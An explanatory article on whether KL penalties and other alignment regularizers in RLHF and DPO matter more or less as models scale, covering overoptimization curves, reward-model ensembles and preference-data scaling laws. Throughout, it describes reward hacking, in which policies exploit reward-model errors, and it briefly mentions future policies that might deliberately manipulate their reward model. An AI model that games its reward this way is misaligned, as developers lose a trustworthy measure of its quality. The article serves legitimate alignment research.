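# Does the value of alignment regularizers grow or shrink with model scale?

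## What alignment regularizers are and what they hold back

Alignment regularizers are terms and rules that limit how much a language model changes when developers train it on human preferences or other rewards. The most common is the KL penalty, which lowers the model's reward in proportion to how far its behaviour has moved from that of the starting model. Other regularizers cap the size of each update, soften the training targets or mix in earlier training data. Developers use them because the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, and because heavy training on any reward can reduce the model's existing fluency, variety and skill.

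Researchers often tune alignment regularizers on models much smaller than the ones companies release, so it matters whether a regularizer that helps a small model will help a large one more, less, or not at all.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every possible response to a prompt. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but answers questions badly. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the classic way to turn such a model into an assistant. It has three stages, and *Training language models to follow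 instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the numbers for each.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its pretrained model, GPT-3, to imitate them.

Next comes the reward model. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the reward r, for a whole response. Training ties that number to the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that people prefer response a to response b:

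P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 points gives 88%. For each pair of a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is −log σ(r(w) − r(l)). The loss shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so making the reward model more certain always lowers it a little. The labels do not really justify such certainty, because OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

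In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Many newer recipes add a stage with verifiable rewards, where a rule or test, such as a match with a known answer, replaces the reward model.

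### The KL penalty and its solution

Reinforcement learning on the reward alone can make a language model produce incoherent text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of RLHF to pretrained language models, trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone, using a product-review classifier as the reward. Without a penalty, one continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

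The remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. Write π(y) for the probability of response y under the policy and ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is

KL(π, ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ref(y) )

It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model would almost never give. The unit is the nat. Training then maximizes

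E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, ref)

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of the policy's responses and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of moving away. In practice nobody computes the full sum. The training code subtracts β · log(π(y)/ref(y)) from the reward of each response that it samples.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the method to Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was reliable. The first reason would apply even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy under the unpenalized objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. They argue that a full probability distribution is useful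 even in translation or summarization, where one best output might seem to be enough, because it makes it possible to measure the model's uncertainty and because a model's single most likely output is often poor. A more accurate reward model therefore weakens only the second reason for the penalty.

The penalized objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of the textbook, derives. Write r(y) as β · log exp(r(y)/β) and gather everything under one logarithm:

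E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, ref) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

The values ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution, π\*, and the objective becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at its best, zero, only when the policy equals π\*. So the solution is

π\*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

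The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course, Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference". Korbak and colleagues read it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

How much the policy exploits a reward model's error depends heavily on β. Suppose a reward model gives every response to a prompt the same score, except for one flawed response, which it mistakenly scores 2 points higher. The reference model gives the flawed response 1% of the time. At β = 1 the multiplier is exp(2), about 7.4, and the new probability is 0.074/(0.99 + 0.074), or about 7%. At β = 0.2 the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and the new probability is over 99%.

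| β | Multiplier exp(2/β) | Probability of the flawed response | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The reward model's mistake is the same in every row.

Reward and β enter the solution only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the coefficient. A β of 0.1 may therefore constrain the policy much more with one reward model than with another. Ziegler and colleagues found that even with the same reward and β, runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they instead set a KL target, 6 nats for one task and 10 for another, and used a controller that raised β when the policy overshot the target and lowered it when the policy fell short. Ten nats is a loose limit for a single prompt. Putting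 all probability on one response y gives a KL divergence of log(1/ref(y)) nats, so 10 nats would allow complete collapse onto a response that the reference model gives once in 22,000 tries.

A real training run may also fall short of the solution. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with a known reward and compared the resulting policies with the theoretical optimum at the same KL divergence. A significant gap remained after 2 million training continuations, and longer training closed most of it.

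Direct preference optimization, or DPO, turns the solution around. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took its logarithm and solved for the reward under which a given policy would be optimal:

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Z is too expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

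loss = −log σ( β · log(π(w)/ref(w)) − β · log(π(l)/ref(l)) )

This removes the separate reward model and the sampling during training, while β plays the same role as before. For an 88% preference, the term inside σ must equal 2, so the policy must raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of exp(2/β). That is 7.4 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.2, the same multipliers as in the table. The lower β is, the further the policy must move from the reference model to fit the comparisons.

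### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

The flawed response in the example is a small example of overoptimization, in which the score being optimized (the proxy reward) keeps rising while true quality (the gold reward) falls. Overoptimization is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained policies at a range of KL coefficients and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One policy, which had reached a KL divergence of 250, began its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby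 citing logistics reasons". It used nearly the same stock phrases to summarize posts about a broken fridge and an unfair roommate.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) discusses the two usual explanations for this decline. One is that as the policy changes, it produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the model's scores are unreliable. The other is that the reward model may have learned a misleading cue from that data, and the standard example is length. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in the summarization work scored it higher only 63% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues found the same decline in policies trained with DPO and similar methods, which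 don't use a separate reward model.

Measuring overoptimization takes many judgments of quality, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the ground truth. This gold reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked both scores. Because the gold score takes very little compute, they could see at what point the two scores diverged.

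Gao and colleagues note that the gold model's errors may correlate with those of the proxies, and that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really intend. The labels are also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. All of this probably makes the proxies look somewhat more reliable than reward models trained on real human comparisons. Using a strong language model as the judge, as Rafailov and colleagues did with GPT-4, carries a similar risk.

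### The devices in use

The research on scale deals mainly with six regularizers:

- A KL penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward, which limits the policy's total distance from the reference model.
- A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy from a recent version of itself, and PPO has a form of it built in through clipping.
- Label smoothing trains towards softened targets, such as 0.9 instead of 1, so that a comparison cannot push a reward model or a policy to certainty.
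- A pretraining mix adds next-token prediction on ordinary pretraining text to the objective, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT after RLHF had lowered scores on public language benchmarks.
- Low-rank adapters freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices, which narrows the range of changes that fine-tuning can make.
- Early stopping ends a run before the policy has moved far enough to do damage.

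Alignment regularizers can overlap in what they do. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. Regularizers can also guard against different problems. A trust region limits the size of each policy update but not the total change over training, and mixing in pretraining data protects old skills without making the reward more accurate. Lambert describes the KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations in 2026, but according to the lecture, many recipes for reasoning and tool-using models have dropped it.

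### What "scale" can mean

A training run can be scaled up with a larger policy, a larger reward model, more human comparisons or more optimization, and these affect different parts of the solution above. A larger policy normally means a larger reference model, since the policy starts as a copy of it, and this changes ref(y) (the 1% in the example). A larger reward model or more comparisons should reduce the errors in r (the 2 points). More optimization takes the policy closer to π\*.

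The formula is more sensitive to the reward error than to the reference probability, because only the error is inside the exponential. At β = 0.2, if the reference model gives the flawed response a tenth as often (0.1% of the time), the resulting policy still gives it 96% of the time. Halving the reward error to 1 point instead lowers that to 60%. Real policies face many errors of different sizes, so this is only an indication of where to look.

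Larger reward models and more comparisons both improve the reward, but they are separate factors. The summarization team trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

The amount of optimization is the hardest of the four to measure. Researchers use the number of training steps, the number of responses sampled, or the KL divergence that the policy reaches. KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of the same method but works poorly across methods. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for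 a similar gain in reward, and advise against using KL to compare the two.

Published experiments often change several of these quantities at once. In the summarization work, the policy and the reward model were always the same size, so the 1.3-billion-parameter and 6.7-billion-parameter results differ in both. For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters, even with a policy of 175 billion, partly because training the largest reward models could be unstable. Gao and colleagues varied the quantities one at a time but tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Comparisons across years are even harder to interpret. By Lambert's count, Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and a million preference pairs, while InstructGPT used tens of thousands of prompts.

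## What it means for a regularizer's value to grow or shrink

Even when only one kind of scale changes, the same experiment can show that a regularizer matters more in large models or that it matters less, depending on which number researchers compare across sizes.

Let N be the size of the model and λ the strength of a regularizer, which for a KL penalty is the coefficient β. Let Q(λ, N) be the model's true quality after training. The value of the regularizer at size N is

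V(N) = max over λ of Q(λ, N) − Q(0, N)

To measure a regularizer's value, V, a researcher trains models of size N at several regularization strengths, including zero, takes the best score, and subtracts the score from the same training without the regularizer. The value grows with scale if V is higher at larger N. Because zero strength is included, V is never negative, and a regularizer that only does harm has a value of zero. N can also stand for reward model size, the number of comparisons, or the length of training.

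Q has to measure true quality, such as the gold reward or human judgment. If Q were the proxy reward, a KL penalty would nearly always look useless, because the policy can raise the proxy reward further without one.

### One sweep, several answers

Suppose a team trains a small model and a large one at three KL coefficients and scores the results out of 100. These numbers are invented.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 |
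|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 44 | 47 |
| Large model | 60 | 70 | 66 |

The gain at the best β, which is V, grows from 7 points on the small model to 10 on the large one. But if a team chooses β = 0.05 for the small model and reuses it on the large one, the gain shrinks from 7 points to 6. The best β also falls, from 0.05 to 0.01, which suggests that the large model needs less regularization. All three results are correct and come from the same six scores. V measures how much quality a developer would lose by leaving the regularizer out. The gain at β = 0.05 measures how much an old setting helps a new model, and the best β is a setting, not a measure of the regularizer's value. Comparisons at different fixed strengths can also disagree, since at β = 0.01 the gain grows from 4 points to 10.

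Dividing the gain by the unregularized score gives another answer. The small model gains 7 points on a score of 40, or 17.5%, and the large one gains 10 on 60, or 16.7%, so the relative gain shrinks slightly. But as a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gain more than doubles, from 12% to 25%. Even comparing gains in points can be misleading, because going from 60 to 70 may be harder or easier than going from 40 to 50. The safest practice is to report the raw scores along with any gain.

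Real experiments produce the same disagreement. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured V almost exactly as defined above. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions and tuned each regularizer's strength separately at each size. The score is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4.1 Nano, which also supplied the preference labels, preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

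| Policy size | No regularizer | Best KL penalty | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 4.1 | 32% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 5.9 | 27% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 8.6 | 19% |

The gain doubles in points but falls by about 40% in relative terms. The trend covers only three small model sizes, and the 1.5-billion-parameter runs lasted 1,000 steps while the others lasted 500.

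The best strength for a regularizer can also rise with model size. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied weight decay, a pretraining regularizer that pulls a model's weights towards zero. They trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and found that the best weight decay was 0.8 at 150 million parameters, 1.6 at 300 million, and 3.2 at both 600 million and 1.4 billion. When they kept the smallest model's 0.8 at every size, the loss no longer improved steadily with size, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the larger models were worse. When the data grew in proportion to the model, however, the best weight decay stayed at about 0.8.

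The same β can also constrain policies of different sizes by different amounts, just as it can with different reward models. Lambert notes that the best β in DPO varies with the model and its training data. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that effective KL budgets differ between Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

### Errors in estimating the value

V compares two scores, and a careless search over hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate) can distort either. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters under hundreds of hyperparameter settings. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. Four settings drawn at random would include at least one that close 28% of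 the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger.

If the same pattern holds in alignment training, trying only a few settings will understate the best score most in small models. Suppose a team starts from a recipe that was well tuned without the regularizer and tries only a few settings with it. Its estimate of V will be too low in the small models, so V will seem to grow with scale.

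Random variation inflates the estimate when the best of several regularizer strengths is chosen, because the maximum of several noisy scores is biased upwards. If a regularizer has no effect and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five strengths, with one run each, will beat the unregularized run by about 1.2 points on average. Noise of this size is realistic. In mathematics experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues found standard deviations of between 0.3 and 3.8 points across three random seeds. If small models are noisier than large ones, the bias will make the regularizer's value appear to shrink with scale. Rerunning the winning strength with new seeds removes the bias.

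The unregularized score also depends on which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) the researcher evaluates. A run that overoptimizes has a better checkpoint before the end, so using the final one for Q(0, N) credits the regularizer with gains that early stopping would have produced. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all their runs early, including the unregularized ones, so the gains they report are in addition to those from early stopping.

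### A better frontier or an earlier stop

A training method's frontier is the best true quality its policy reaches at each KL divergence from the reference model. A regularizer may raise this frontier, or it may only make the policy stop at a better point on the existing frontier.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unregularized policy peaks at a quality of 62 at 10 nats, then declines to 50 by the end of the run at 40 nats. A penalty that stops this policy at 10 nats adds 12 points over the final checkpoint and none over the best one. A regularizer that reaches 66 at 10 nats adds 16 points over the final checkpoint and 4 over the best one. Gao and colleagues' KL penalty, like the first penalty, only stopped the policy sooner.

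The difference matters for scale because the value of a stopping device depends on how far past its peak the unregularized run goes, which researchers choose when they set the run's length. If they train larger models for longer, the device's value will grow even if model size makes no difference. In some settings, a stopping device would also gain little. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak automated grader and checked them with a reference panel of other graders. Keeping the last checkpoint instead of the best one lowered the panel's score by between 0.45% and 1.81%.

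Regularizers that act like early stopping are still useful in practice, because finding the best checkpoint requires a trustworthy measure of quality. A developer who has only the proxy reward may be unable to tell when quality peaks.

Reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, show how researchers can tell the two effects apart. In theory, a reset should only weaken the penalty. The first round of training gives a policy proportional to ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). With that policy as the new reference, the second round multiplies by exp(r(y)/β) again and gives ref(y) · exp(2r(y)/β), which is the solution for a coefficient of β/2. After i rounds, the effective coefficient is β/i. If training always reached its optimum, a developer could get the same result by choosing a lower β at the start.

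Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts. No fixed β they tried matched the gold scores reached with resets. The gold reward model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a tuned fixed penalty and 78.1% of the time with resets. They attribute the difference to resets steering training toward regions where small changes in the policy's weights hardly alter the reward and where the reward model is more accurate.

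Comparing each method at its own peak rules out early stopping more simply. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) makes this comparison with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Its method builds on GRPO, a variant of PPO, and adds a bonus to the reward as a hedge against the reward model's errors. The method's gain in gold reward peaked at 1.43, at a KL divergence of 32 nats. GRPO's gain peaked at 1.27, at 39 nats, so stopping the GRPO run earlier or later could not have raised its gain to 1.43.

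Frontier plots can mislead when the methods measure distance differently. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) penalizes a 7-billion-parameter policy for its distance from both the starting model and a recent version of itself, and reports higher reward at lower KL than standard methods. But the KL plotted for the new method is a weighted mix of the two distances. A policy is normally much closer to a recent version of itself than to the starting model, so part of the apparent reduction in KL comes from the choice of measure. The method also won more head-to-head comparisons, which do not depend on KL.

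### Why the value might shrink

A limit on how far the policy moves prevents some damage and also blocks some improvement. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this trade-off for the KL penalty, which at higher β suppressed harmful drift and useful exploration alike. V is the damage prevented minus the improvement lost, at the strength where the difference is largest. The argument for a shrinking value holds that larger models leave less damage to prevent. It has two premises about scale:

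- Larger reward models err less. If their mistakes are smaller, a policy can optimize harder before it exploits them. An experiment could refute this by enlarging the reward model, with the policy and the comparisons fixed, and finding just as large a gap between proxy and gold reward at each KL divergence. Better accuracy on held-out comparisons would not be enough to support the premise, because training moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the comparisons.
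- Larger policies start better and need to move less. Lambert suggests that bigger policies have more room to raise the reward while staying at a smaller KL divergence. Gao and colleagues reasoned that one might expect the gold reward of a larger policy to peak earlier. The premise fails if small and large policies, trained against the same reward model, peak at the same KL divergence.

The argument also assumes that a regularizer mainly guards against reward errors, which is not true of a penalty that mostly preserves variety or existing skills.

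### Why the value might grow

The opposing argument is that scale increases the pressure on the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, put it in general terms. A reward compresses complicated human goals into a much simpler signal, and a more expressive policy has more ways to exploit what the compression leaves out. The case for a growing value rests on three premises:

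- More capable policies find more errors. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, define an agent's optimization power as the range of policies it can effectively search, which depends on model size and training steps, among other things. A larger policy should then come across flaws that a smaller one misses. An experiment could refute this by training policies of several sizes against one fixed reward and finding that the gap between proxy and true reward stays the same or narrows.
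- More capacity permits more overconfidence. Since wider reward gaps always lower the preference loss, a larger model may widen them on more of its training pairs, including the mislabeled ones. If three people in four prefer one response, the correct gap is about 1.1 points, while a gap of 4 points amounts to 98% certainty. The premise fails if the probabilities of larger models match people's actual choices on new comparisons as well as those of smaller models do.
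- More training applies more pressure. Developers often give larger models longer runs, and a longer run takes the policy further into the region where the reward is wrong. An experiment could refute this by extending an unregularized run well beyond its usual length without any fall in true quality. Comparisons that give every size the same number of steps do not test it.

All five premises can be true together because they concern different parts of a training run. An experiment that enlarges only the policy measures the net effect of the policy's better starting point and its greater ability to find the reward model's errors. One that enlarges only the reward model measures the net effect of smaller errors and any added overconfidence.

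## Larger reward models and more preference data

Gao and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether larger reward models err less, and later researchers have copied their set-up. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters, turned the KL penalty off and varied only the size of the proxy reward model, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

### The overoptimization curve

One formula fitted the rise and fall of the gold reward for every size of reward model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The gain in gold reward is then

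R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where log is the natural logarithm, as before, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The constant a sets how quickly the gold reward rises early on, and b sets how quickly the gains fade. The slope of the curve is a − b − b · log d, so every doubling of d lowers the slope by about 0.7b. The gold reward peaks where the slope reaches zero:

log d = a/b − 1

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of d · (a − a + b) = b · d.

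Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. They attribute b mainly to the reward model's mistakes on responses unlike those it was trained on, where a cue such as length no longer correlates with quality. On this reading, b falls because larger reward models make fewer of these mistakes.

The advantage of a larger reward model appears late in training. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the gain is a regardless of b, and the curves separate only as d increases further. They then separate quickly, because the position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b. The table below uses an invented value of a = 1 and carries every run to d = 12, or 144 nats.

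| b | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at d = 12 | Saved by stopping at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7 | 1.36 | −2.91 | 4.27 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 0.07 | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 3.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.02 | 4.55 | 0 (peak not reached) |

Since the KL penalty acted like early stopping in these experiments, the last column is also the value V of a well-chosen penalty for a run of this length. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts that value from 1.72 to 0.04. At b = 0.25 the run ends before the peak, so a penalty could only slow the policy's improvement.

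The formula has had some success at prediction. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues chose a similar curve, d · (a − b · d), after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning version cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating either curve to much more capable models. Their GPT-3-era policies could not deliberately manipulate a reward model, and Gao and colleagues expect that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

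### Preference models trained on separate halves of the data

Researchers can also detect overoptimization without a gold model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimized the policy against the first reward model and used the second only for grading. Both scores should rise if the policy learns something people generally like, but only the first should rise if it exploits quirks of the first half of the data.

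The team did this with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When both reward models had 52 billion parameters, their scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the held-out one did.

Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. In one set of runs, they trained each policy against a reward model of the same size, and a 52-billion-parameter grader eventually gave poor scores to the policies trained against small reward models. Those policies were also small, so the result does not isolate the effect of reward model size. Bai and colleagues also found that larger graders separated good policies from bad ones more sharply.

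The test probably misses errors that both reward models share. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers judging the same kinds of responses, so if both halves favor long answers, the two scores will rise together while true quality falls. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in correlated ways.

Their KL coefficient was only 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward, and a reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of just 52.5%. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". With a coefficient that small, PPO's clipping and the length of the run were the main limits on the policy.

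### More comparisons and fresher ones

Gao and colleagues fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but a and b changed less regularly than they had with model size.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, while training on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not change the gold reward, so improving the reward models took new comparisons, not just more training steps.

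Larger reward models improved faster once they passed this threshold, but they did not pass it much earlier. So a bigger reward model does not remove the need for a regularizer when there is very little data. Gao and colleagues caution that the threshold finding contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results and may be specific to their set-up.

The relative importance of data and model size also varies between datasets. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their reward models' accuracy on helpfulness comparisons. In this formula, doubling the data raises accuracy about twice as much as doubling the model size does. In OpenAI's earlier summarization work, doubling the model size raised accuracy more than doubling the data did.

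The choice of responses to compare can matter as much as the number of comparisons. Reward models are least reliable on responses better than those they learned from, so about once a week Bai and colleagues collected comparisons of their latest policies' responses and retrained the reward model. To control for dataset size, they trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only responses from early models, and the other contained an even mix of responses from early, improved and RLHF-trained models. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the reward model that learned from the mixed dataset.

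The overoptimization curve gives an idealized estimate of what such rounds can achieve. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a run of length d into k rounds raises the final gold reward by b · d · log k. The peak gold reward becomes k times higher and occurs at k times the distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, two rounds would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 9.

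Real gains have been smaller. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest ones. However, the gains tapered off after three rounds for most methods, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth for every method.

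### A law for the amount of preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL budget in nats. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit, so extra budget is wasted once K exceeds log M, and extra data is wasted while K is the smaller of the two.

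The proof treats alignment as picking the best item from a large collection. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution, which we can scale to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each prompt, a random fraction p of all responses is relevant, and the policy must choose among those. Two separate arguments then show that the gain is limited.

- **The KL budget.** The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so on average its choices score 0. To reach an average of g, a policy has to shift probability towards the upper tail of the distribution, and this costs at least g²/2 nats. A budget of K nats can therefore buy a gain of at most √(2K), which is 2 standard deviations for 2 nats and 4 for 8 nats.
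- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so it can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The best of n normal draws is on average at most √(2 log n), and it grows very slowly. It is about 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.9 for 10,000.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes within a constant factor of the limit. They compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant response that its budget allows. A version of the argument works when the labels are noisy.

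More preference data only slowly reduces the need to limit KL, because the KL it can support grows with log M. A hundredfold increase in M supports at most about 4.6 more nats. The constructed dataset ranks only √(2M) responses, so it guarantees half that increase, about 2.3 nats. Both figures assume an ideal reweighting of the reference model's responses. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain, so a developer should not simply add 4.6 nats to the budget of a PPO run.

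To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They repeated the measurement for the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses.

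With clean labels, √log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with best-of-n sampling, √log M explained 99.2%, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as √M, but for this proxy it cannot distinguish √log M from log M. For the two larger proxies, √log M fit better when the labels were clean. With noisy labels, where about a third of the comparisons were flipped, the fits for the two smaller proxies fell to around 95% or 96%.

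Each dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest, with M = 600, covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore measures the combined benefit of more varied prompts and more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, and their formula gives an upper bound on the gold reward but does not describe how far it falls afterwards. The formula can help in choosing a KL budget but does not give the value of a penalty.

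### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can train several copies of a reward model instead of one larger one, and distrust scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or taking the average and subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance. The last two methods make the reward conservative, because one reward model that scores a response too highly cannot raise the combined score alone.

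Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their gold model had 7 billion. In their main experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single 44-million-parameter reward model, eliminating overoptimization under PPO required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. With a conservative ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. Without a KL penalty, the ensemble reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

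Coste and colleagues also measured the gain from ensembles at three reward model sizes. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the final response obtained with the variance-penalized ensemble higher than the one obtained with a single reward model.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61% | 59% |
| 44 million | 58% | 63% |
| 1.3 billion | 74% | 63% |

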